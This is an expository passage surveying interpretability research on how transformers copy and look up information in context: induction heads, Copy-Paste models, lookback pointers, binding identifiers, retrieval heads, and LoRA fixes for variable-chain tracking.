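The standard test for induction heads uses random tokens, so it can miss heads that copy meaningful units, such as whole words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for both these heads and token-level induction heads in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. A tokenizer might split "waxwing" into w, ax and wing. At the position just before the word, a token-level induction head predicts only the next token, w. If a head at that position also makes ax more likely as the token after next, it may be copying the whole word.

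Feucht and colleagues measured this by activation patching. They took a head's output from a prompt in which the word had appeared before and inserted it into a prompt in which the word hadn't. They classed heads that raised the probability of the word's second token as concept-level induction heads, and heads that raised the probability of the next random token as token-level ones. The two groups barely overlapped. Token-level heads tended to attend to the next token to be copied, and concept-level heads to the last token of the next word, where the network may already have combined the word's parts.

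Removing each group from Llama-2-7B had different effects.

| Task | Token-level heads removed | Concept-level heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Much worse |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

Each group of heads was needed for something the other couldn't do, and either could copy English words. This means neither group was simply more important, since removing it would then have done more harm on every task. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the results of removing token-level heads from Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

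With 32 token-level heads removed, Llama-2-7B tended to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy, keeping the meaning but rearranging phrases and changing small words. Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a short program, replaced a loop with a more compact expression that produced the same list. The concept-level route seems to preserve a passage's meaning but not its exact wording.

Feucht and colleagues also distinguished concept-level heads, which in translation supply the meaning of the word, from function-vector heads, which supply the language to answer in. They took the output of concept-level heads while the model was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to give the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the output of function-vector heads from another translation prompt changed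 the answer's language but not its meaning.

The separation is not complete, because the head with the highest concept-copying score was also the top function-vector head in both Llama models. Yin and Steinhardt selected induction heads by their attention to repeated random tokens, which mainly identifies token-level heads. So their ablations are evidence against a large role for literal copying in few-shot learning, but a broader kind of induction, which matches and retrieves meanings, could still be important.

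### Training with copying discouraged

Ablation shows which heads a finished model uses, but not whether the model needed to learn copying first. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin et al., 2025) introduces a training method called Hapax to address this. Whenever induction would give the right answer, Hapax leaves that prediction out of the loss. The repetitions stay in the text, but training does not directly reward the model for predicting them.

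The excluded tokens, which copying could correctly predict, made up 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion tokens in the training data, or 31.7%. In Aoyama and colleagues' terms, this share is frequency multiplied by reliability. Its size suggests why induction heads matter so much for the loss on ordinary text.

Comparing Hapax with ordinary training tests Yin and Steinhardt's idea that learning induction helps a model develop few-shot learning later. If a model learns few-shot tasks well despite much weaker copying, strong induction heads are not a necessary stage. Poor few-shot learning would be harder to interpret, because Hapax also removes almost a third of the training signal. The main comparison uses one random seed for each kind of training, so small differences could be due to chance. Hapax also reduces the pressure to copy but doesn't prevent induction heads from forming, so their strength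 has to be measured as well.

### Building copying into the model

In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) gave models a separate component for copying. A Copy-Paste model makes the usual prediction from the last vector in the residual stream. It also uses this vector as a query, which it compares with keys made from the final vectors at the positions in its context. As in a pointer network, the attention weights themselves are the output. The probability of copying a token is the total weight on all positions where it occurs.

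The model combines the two predictions:

p(v) = (1 − λ) p_vocabulary(v) + λ p_copy(v)

The number λ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the context. The ordinary output layer controls whether copying is used, and the copy component can still copy nothing if nothing in the context is suitable. For example, if the ordinary output gives B a probability of 0.1, the copy component gives it 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the final probability of B is 0.5. Training uses only the usual next-token loss, so the model has to learn from that loss when to copy and what to copy.

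The copy component replaces only the induction head, not the whole induction circuit. Earlier layers must still perform the function of the previous-token head.

Godey and Artzi compared Copy-Paste models with standard ones at 1.7 billion parameters by giving them a random sequence twice in a row. They counted a head as an induction head if its average attention to the correct earlier token was above 0.3. When the two copies totaled 128 tokens, the Copy-Paste models had 4 induction heads in their ordinary layers and the standard models had 13 to 15.

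The models with fewer induction heads copied better. With full attention, the Copy-Paste model predicted the second half of the sequence almost perfectly at every length tested. At 2,048 tokens, the standard model had a loss of 13.8 on that half, worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor measure of how well a model copies when another component can do the same matching and copying. Because the added component itself performs induction, these results don't show that models can do without it.

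Standard transformers already have attention heads that can find the right token, so Godey and Artzi looked for the difficulty in the output layer, which turns a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens. During training, the gradients for these scores must pass back through this narrow layer. In their 135-million-parameter models, this lost more than 99% of the gradient's size. The copy component scores each position in the context instead of each vocabulary token, and it preserved up to 85% of the gradient's size at early positions.

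In a test on sequences that repeat a single random symbol, standard models of width 576 learned the task with small vocabularies but reached only 34% accuracy with 512,000 symbols. Copy-Paste models solved it at every vocabulary size. The copy component did not improve models that read individual bytes, which have only 257 possible symbols. Both results fit the idea that standard models struggle because their output layer is too narrow for a large vocabulary.

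Adding a component changes both what a model can represent and how it learns, so these comparisons don't separate the two effects. Godey and Artzi came closer to separating them by keeping the copy component but stopping its gradients from reaching the earlier layers. The model could still represent the same functions, yet most of the benefit disappeared. Much of the improvement therefore came from a better training signal for the rest of the network.

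## Pointers and chained lookup in pretrained language models

An induction head helps only when the text repeats the token that came just before the answer. Most questions about a text don't meet this condition. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and someone asks what the cup contains. Researchers often describe this kind of lookup in terms of pointers. At one position, the model holds information that identifies another position, and it then fetches what is stored there.

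Any head that finds the right token could be called a pointer after the fact, so researchers can test the description by moving the supposed pointer into a different text. A pointer to "the second drink" should fetch whatever drink comes second in the new text, even if that drink is not the answer to either text's question.

### The lookback mechanism

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this kind on short stories in which two characters each fill a container, followed by a question about what one character believes a container holds. For the story about Bob and Carla and the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the paper proposes the following steps.

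1. The model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each second.
2. At "coffee", it stores copies of the labels for Carla and the cup. These copies are an address. Next to them is a payload, the label "second drink".
3. When the question comes, the model copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the last position, where they act as a pointer.
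4. Attention matches the pointer with the address at "coffee" and brings back the payload, "second drink".
5. This label is now a pointer itself. Attention matches it with the same label at "coffee" and brings back the word.

Prakash and colleagues call each such match a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places, and a query-key match later connects the copies. In this story the model looks back at "coffee" twice, first for a label and then for the word.

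They tested the steps by patching vectors from a second story into the first. The table gives results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, on 80 stories that it answered correctly. The original answer is always "coffee".

| Vectors replaced | Source of the new vectors | Predicted answer | Layers where this happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last position | A story where the answer is "tea", the first drink | tea | After 56 |
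| Last position | The same story | beer | 34 to 52 |
| Both drinks | The same story with its two sentences swapped | beer | 33 to 38 |
| Characters and objects, with the drinks' vectors held fixed | A story with characters and objects in the other order | beer | 20 to 34 |

The second row is the best evidence for a pointer. "Beer" answers neither story's question, but it is the first drink in the original story. The patched vector must therefore have carried something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. When the same patch is applied a few layers later, it carries the word "tea" itself.

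The last row tests whether the address and the pointer are copied from the same source. If they are, changing only the source should change both copies and leave the answer the same. The answer should flip only if the address is held fixed, and Prakash and colleagues confirmed that the drinks' vectors had to be held fixed for this to happen.

Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for stories that mention whether one character can see the other. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer up to layer 23, and patching the question changed it from layer 31. Between those layers, only patching both worked. They attribute this gap to a mismatch between an old pointer and a new address. Their explanation fits the results, but patching both places would work under almost any account in which the information is split between them, so this is weaker evidence than the "beer"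 result.

The stories contain only two characters, so the labels only need to distinguish the first from the second. The analysis uses only stories that the model answers correctly, so the results describe successful lookups and don't explain failures. Prakash and colleagues also analysed Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B.

According to Prakash and colleagues, lookbacks differ fundamentally from induction heads, because an induction circuit copies a token only to the position after it and makes no second copy for the query. It doesn't need one, though, because the text already repeats the token. Both mechanisms use the same matching step, but a lookback must also build its query from labels that the text never states.

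### Binding identifiers

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) describes a precursor to these labels. The model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then has to name the city where one of them lives. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each person and their country a shared abstract label, called a binding identifier. The model records this label by adding one vector to the person's representation and another to the country's. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country whose identifier matches his.

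If the model simply adds these vectors, the identifiers can be swapped by addition and subtraction. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the vector added to the second country and the one added to the first by averaging over many contexts. They added this difference to the first country's representation and subtracted it from the second's. They did the same for the people, using a separately estimated difference. These are the resulting accuracies for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

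| Identifiers exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of identifiers makes the model give the other person's city nearly every time, and swapping both sets restores the right answers. Replacing the estimated difference with random vectors leaves accuracy at 0.97 or higher, so the effect depends on the direction of the change.

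They also altered the position encodings so that the two people, or the two countries, gradually traded places in the text while keeping their identifiers. The answers hardly changed, which shows that the lookup doesn't depend on where the tokens are. The model could still have assigned the identifiers by order of appearance, so the result is compatible with the ordering labels of Prakash and colleagues.

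Feng and Steinhardt found binding identifiers in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and identifiers from one task also worked in others. One question-answering task relied on a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

### Where position alone predicts wrongly

Two or three pairs are an easy test, so cases with more items are also informative. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and examined what the vector at the last position contains just before the model retrieves its answer. They considered three possibilities: the number of the group (positional), the item named in the question (lexical), or a direct pointer to the answer (reflexive). They designed pairs of texts so that patching would produce a different answer under each possibility.

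| | First group | Second group | Third group | Fourth group | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann loves ale | Joe loves jam | Pete loves pie | Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? |
| Second text | Joe loves ale | Ann loves pie | Pete loves jam | Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? |

Suppose we patch the last position's vector from the second text into the original. If the vector contains "group 2", the model will answer "jam". If it contains "Ann", the model will answer "ale". If it contains a pointer to "pie", the model will answer "pie".

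With 20 groups, the positional account worked well near the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it explained only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers. Many other answers came from groups close to the predicted one, so the model seemed to represent position approximately. We would expect this from a soft match if neighbouring groups have similar labels. Feng and Steinhardt had already found that binding identifiers become harder to tell apart as the distance between them shrinks.

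The other two mechanisms gave sharper answers, and word order determined which one mattered. When the question is "What does Tim love?", the position of "tea" can hold a copy of "Tim", so the model can find "tea" by searching for that name. When the question is "Who loves tea?", the same kind of search can't work, because the causal mask prevents the position of "Tim" from receiving information about "tea", which comes later. The model then relied mainly on a direct pointer to "Tim", which an earlier step must have found by starting from "tea".

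A patched pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second text whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the original. Patching at the usual layer did not produce "cod", as we would expect from a pointer with nothing to point to. Patching one layer later did. The model could therefore give an answer that was absent from the text, and the representation patched at the earlier layer was not yet the answer.

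They then fitted a formula to the model's probabilities over the 20 groups after patching. The formula is the sum of a bell curve around the positional prediction and a single spike for each of the other two mechanisms. Its fit is scored on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical distributions, and the scores are averaged over the three possible positions of the answer within its group.

| Account of the vector | Similarity to Gemma-2-2B's answers |
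|---|---|
| Exact position only | 0.44 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.50 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| Exact position with the lexical and reflexive mechanisms | 0.85 |
| Blurred position with the lexical and reflexive mechanisms | 0.95 |

The purely positional account scores worse than a baseline that assumes nothing, partly because this measure penalizes confident errors. Either blurring the position or adding the other two mechanisms improves the score considerably.

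The full formula has separate fitted weights for each group, so 0.95 measures how well it describes the data more than how much it explains. But the same mixture of mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers inserted up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. They suggest this might explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

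These findings are evidence against the model using a single pointer that holds an exact position. They are compatible with a broader definition of a pointer, since all three mechanisms hold something that identifies the answer before the model fetches it.

### Retrieval heads

Patching the last position shows what the model uses for its lookup, but not which heads fetch the information. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) looked for these heads with a standard test that places a short sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text. The model has to copy the needle in reply to a question.

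*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes a head as retrieving a token when the position the head attends to most is inside the needle and holds the token the model is about to output. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it retrieves. The paper starts from this earlier definition and aims to improve long-context models by optimizing retrieval heads.

The 2024 paper reports that models derived from a common base model use the same retrieval heads, even after further training on long texts or conversations. Some methods for compressing the context cause factual errors, which the paper attributes to the loss of these heads. Such compression can also discard information that other heads need, so ablating only the retrieval heads is a cleaner test of their role.

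A head can get a high retrieval score through several mechanisms. An ordinary induction head can score highly without using the question, because once the model has output the first word of the needle, the head can find each following word by matching the one before it. Scoring only the needle's first token would distinguish this kind of head from one that uses the question. The score also doesn't measure what a head copies. In the story about Carla, a head that attends to "coffee" but copies only its ordering label would count as retrieving "coffee".

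### What queries and keys match on

To learn why a head attends to a token, we have to look inside the query-key match. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. If the query position contains features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the key position contains features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ, then the attention score is

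Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ) + terms for biases and for what the features miss

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features. This is the same expansion that gave four terms for the sequence A B C A, with learned features in place of token embeddings.

One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude completes with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that the heads mainly matched on whether a token was a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle. In the textbook circuit, the second "Aunt" would instead match a copy of "Aunt" stored at "Sally". When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally" in 3% to 10% of the heads, Claude predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

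The previous step also used content, matching first-name features at "Sally" with features at "Aunt" for a title that precedes a name. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position out of their analysis, though it may also matter.

Another prompt mentions Aunt Mary Sue and ends with "Aunt Mary". The textbook match did appear for this prompt, between "Mary" in the query and "the token after Mary" in the key. The match on names of aunts and uncles contributed separately. These contributions add up, as they do when matching on longer prefixes, so several loose criteria can together select one token quite sharply.

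Other heads matched on more abstract features. In a multiple-choice question, they matched on a feature that marks a correct answer. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", features for opposites in the query helped select the heads' target, and suppressing those features made Claude produce synonyms such as "faible".

A query-key match can serve as a comparison rather than a pointer. When Claude was asked whether a banana is yellow, it used one group of heads that attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group that do so when they don't. Which group attends determines the answer. Changing the colour feature in these heads' queries from yellow to red was enough to turn "Yes" into "No".

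The method explains attention scores before the softmax, so it can show why one position scored highly but not directly why it received more attention than the others. Each example is a single prompt chosen for study, and the features left part of the computation unexplained. In the multiple-choice example, the researchers could not trace how the model determined which answer was correct.

### Where chains stop

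So far the models have had to follow one or two links. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, tested longer chains with short programs such as

K = apple, B = K, D = B, print(D)

The answer is "apple", and this chain has three lines. Each program mixes two or three such chains, so the model can't succeed by naming the only noun. The model must answer without writing out intermediate steps.

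Jin and colleagues tested 13 pretrained models with 16 to 64 layers and measured the longest chain on which each model chose the right noun out of three at least 80% of the time, interpolating between tested lengths. This length was only 1.4 to 3.6 lines, with a median of 2.2. Sanford and colleagues' doubling construction would need about six layers for 24 lookups. Insufficient depth alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, and more layers didn't reliably help: OLMo-3 reached about 2.6 lines with either 32 or 64 layers.

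To find where the models stop following pointers, the researchers redirected one line of a program, for example by changing B = K to B = M, so that the answer changed. They then restored the original vector at one position and layer and measured how far the original answer recovered. Restoring the vector on the changed line recovers the answer while the pointer's information is still only on that line, but not after the last position has read it.

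In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, this effect fell below half at about layer 20. The last position did not take in the noun itself until about layer 32. Blocking the last position's attention to pointer lines between those layers hardly changed the answers, so the model stops reading pointers well before its last layer.

Across the 13 models, a pointer's effect took about seven layers to fall from 90% to 10%, and this number didn't grow with the model's depth. In a 64-layer model, the reading stage starts later than in a shallower one but spans about as many layers.

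The model also does part of the lookup at the program's lines. Jin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell from each line's vector which chain the line belonged to. In Qwen3-8B this worked only for the first four lines of a chain, and in the other models it stopped at lines three to five. At the last position, the model can then resolve one or two more links, but not a long series of them.

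### Restoring longer chains

Jin and colleagues then trained a small addition to the model and left all its original weights frozen. At the input of one layer, it replaces the residual-stream vector h at every position with

sh + BAh

Here s is a number close to 1, A reduces the vector to eight numbers, and B expands them back to the original length. This kind of low-rank change is called LoRA. Qwen3-8B's vectors have 4,096 entries, so the change adds 2 × 8 × 4,096 + 1 = 65,537 trainable parameters to a model that has about 8 billion.

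The training data consisted of two-chain programs of up to 20 lines. A penalty kept the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the original ones, and perplexity on that text rose only from 10.14 to 10.148. These are the percentages of programs for which the model ranked the right noun first in its whole vocabulary, with the change at layer 14.

| Test programs | Original Qwen3-8B | With the LoRA |
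|---|---|---|
| Two chains of 4 lines | 57.5 | 100.0 |
| Two chains of 16 lines | 15.5 | 98.5 |
| Two chains of 24 lines | 15.5 | 99.0 |
| Two chains of 24 lines, randomly interleaved | 17.0 | 76.5 |
| Three chains of 16 lines | 8.0 | 58.0 |

In all but the interleaved programs, the lines are grouped by their place in the chain, so each line is close to the one it refers to. The drop for interleaved programs may mean the learned routine works better at short distances. A version trained on chains of up to 40 lines still got 88% right at 48 lines.

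Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 99% because the model learned both to answer with one of the two nouns and to follow the chain to the correct one. With two chains, guessing between the nouns would give 50%, so the original model often didn't answer with either. In a matched comparison on 24-line chains, the original model got 17.5% right, a LoRA at layer 26 got 54.5%, and one at layer 14 got 96.5%. The layer 26 LoRA had learned to answer with one of the nouns but chose between them almost at random. About 37 of the 79 points gained at layer 14 could therefore come from the form of the answer, and the other 42 from following the chain.

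The addition changes each position separately, so the frozen attention heads have to move information between lines. With the LoRA in place, the classifier could identify the chain up to line 5 after layer 16, line 9 after layer 20 and line 16 after layer 22. Over the same layers, the distance that heads attended back along the chain grew from two lines to seven. Progress along the chain was faster than one line per layer but did not follow the regular doubling of the theoretical construction.

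Blocking each line's attention to the line it refers to, in layers 14 to 22, brought accuracy on chains of 6 to 12 lines back to about 50%, while blocking it in layers 23 to 29 left accuracy at 98% or more. Moving the LoRA from layer 20 to layer 21, close to where the original model stops reading pointers, cut the reach from 20.5 lines to 5.2.

That stopping point predicted the last useful layer within the planned tolerance in three of four additional models. But across all nine models, choosing the layer 48% of the way through the model predicted it about as well.

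### Unused capacity or a new skill

Jin and colleagues argue that pretraining had already produced the ability to follow long chains. Their best evidence comes from applying the same LoRA training to different checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B.

| Text seen in pretraining | Reach without the LoRA | Reach with the LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 21 billion tokens | Below 2 lines | About 1.5 lines |
| 84 billion tokens | Below 2 lines | 10.2 lines |
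| 336 billion tokens | Below 2 lines | 23.7 lines |

The LoRA has the same size and training in every row, so the increase in the length of chain the model can follow must come from the pretrained weights. After 21 billion tokens of pretraining, the model with its LoRA looked up a single line correctly 99% of the time but followed two-line chains correctly only 58.5% of the time.

A second piece of evidence comes from Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes its vectors through the same 24 layers four times. Adding one fixed vector, the same for every token and program, raised its reach from 2.5 to 7.1 lines. A fixed vector can't contain information about a particular program, so this gain comes from computation the model could already do. A LoRA, whose effect depends on the input, raised the reach to about 27 lines. When the LoRA acted only in the first pass, the unmodified later passes still followed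 the chain to about 26 lines.

Other results suggest that the model learned something. Jin and colleagues trained the LoRA for Qwen3-8B on 19,200 programs with their answers, and trained a separate one for each task format. Before the change, the heads in Ouro that now read far up the chain had mostly looked back no further than one link. Four solved examples in the prompt corrected the form of Ouro's answers but barely increased how far it could follow the chain, so the original model's limit wasn't just a misunderstanding of the task.

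The evidence is consistent with pretraining having produced heads that can follow a link and layers that can pass the result on, and the LoRA having taught the model to keep using them together over a long chain. Calling the whole routine "unused capacity" is therefore too strong, though the term is accurate for the individual heads and layers.

A variant of the experiment is more informative than the main one for the three-part test for learning failures, because the main LoRA slightly changes the architecture by inserting an extra operation between layers. The variant instead adjusted existing weight matrices in layer 14 and still got 90% of the 24-line chains right. An ordinary Qwen3-8B can therefore represent the routine for most such programs, but pretraining did not reach weights that use it. The successful run started from pretrained weights and used specialized data, so it doesn't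 isolate what pretraining lacked.

The benefit also extends to questions in English. Jin and colleagues trained separate LoRAs on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For Qwen3-8B, a LoRA at layer 6 raised the share of exact answers from 52.9% to 64.3%, while one at layer 30 gave no gain. This supports the idea that acting at an early layer matters, but they did not trace the mechanism on these questions, and a single fixed vector at layer 14 gave most of the gain of a LoRA at that layer.

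### Depth and the length of the chain

Jin and colleagues' finding that pointer reading lasts about seven layers raises the question of whether models spend the same number of layers on every problem. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, tested this with family stories. For example, given that Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, the model must complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Each story had 2 to 10 such relations. Unlike a variable's value, the answer need not appear in the text, so the model has to combine relations as well as follow them.

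The researchers read a prediction after every layer by applying the model's output table to the residual stream. In some of the larger models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier when the story was short than when it was long. Most smaller models showed no such difference. In patching experiments, models generally started moving information between tokens at an earlier layer when the story was longer.

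The two studies are compatible. Jin and colleagues compared models of different depths on similar chains, while Curth and colleagues compared chains of different lengths in the same model. A model can use more layers for a longer story and still stop before following every link.

Curth and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either adjusting only the attention weights with LoRA or changing every weight. Both methods taught the models to solve new stories of up to 10 links. The models with every weight changed used much more of their depth, but they lost their general ability to model language, and their accuracy fell on stories of 11 to 15 links. The LoRA models kept both their language ability and their accuracy on these longer stories.

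The researchers suggest that the fully retrained models had no layers left for longer chains. It is less clear why the LoRA models did better, because the longer stories may be easier than they look. All the families have only three generations, so a story with 15 links must contain many siblings, and adding a sibling to the chain usually doesn't change the answer.
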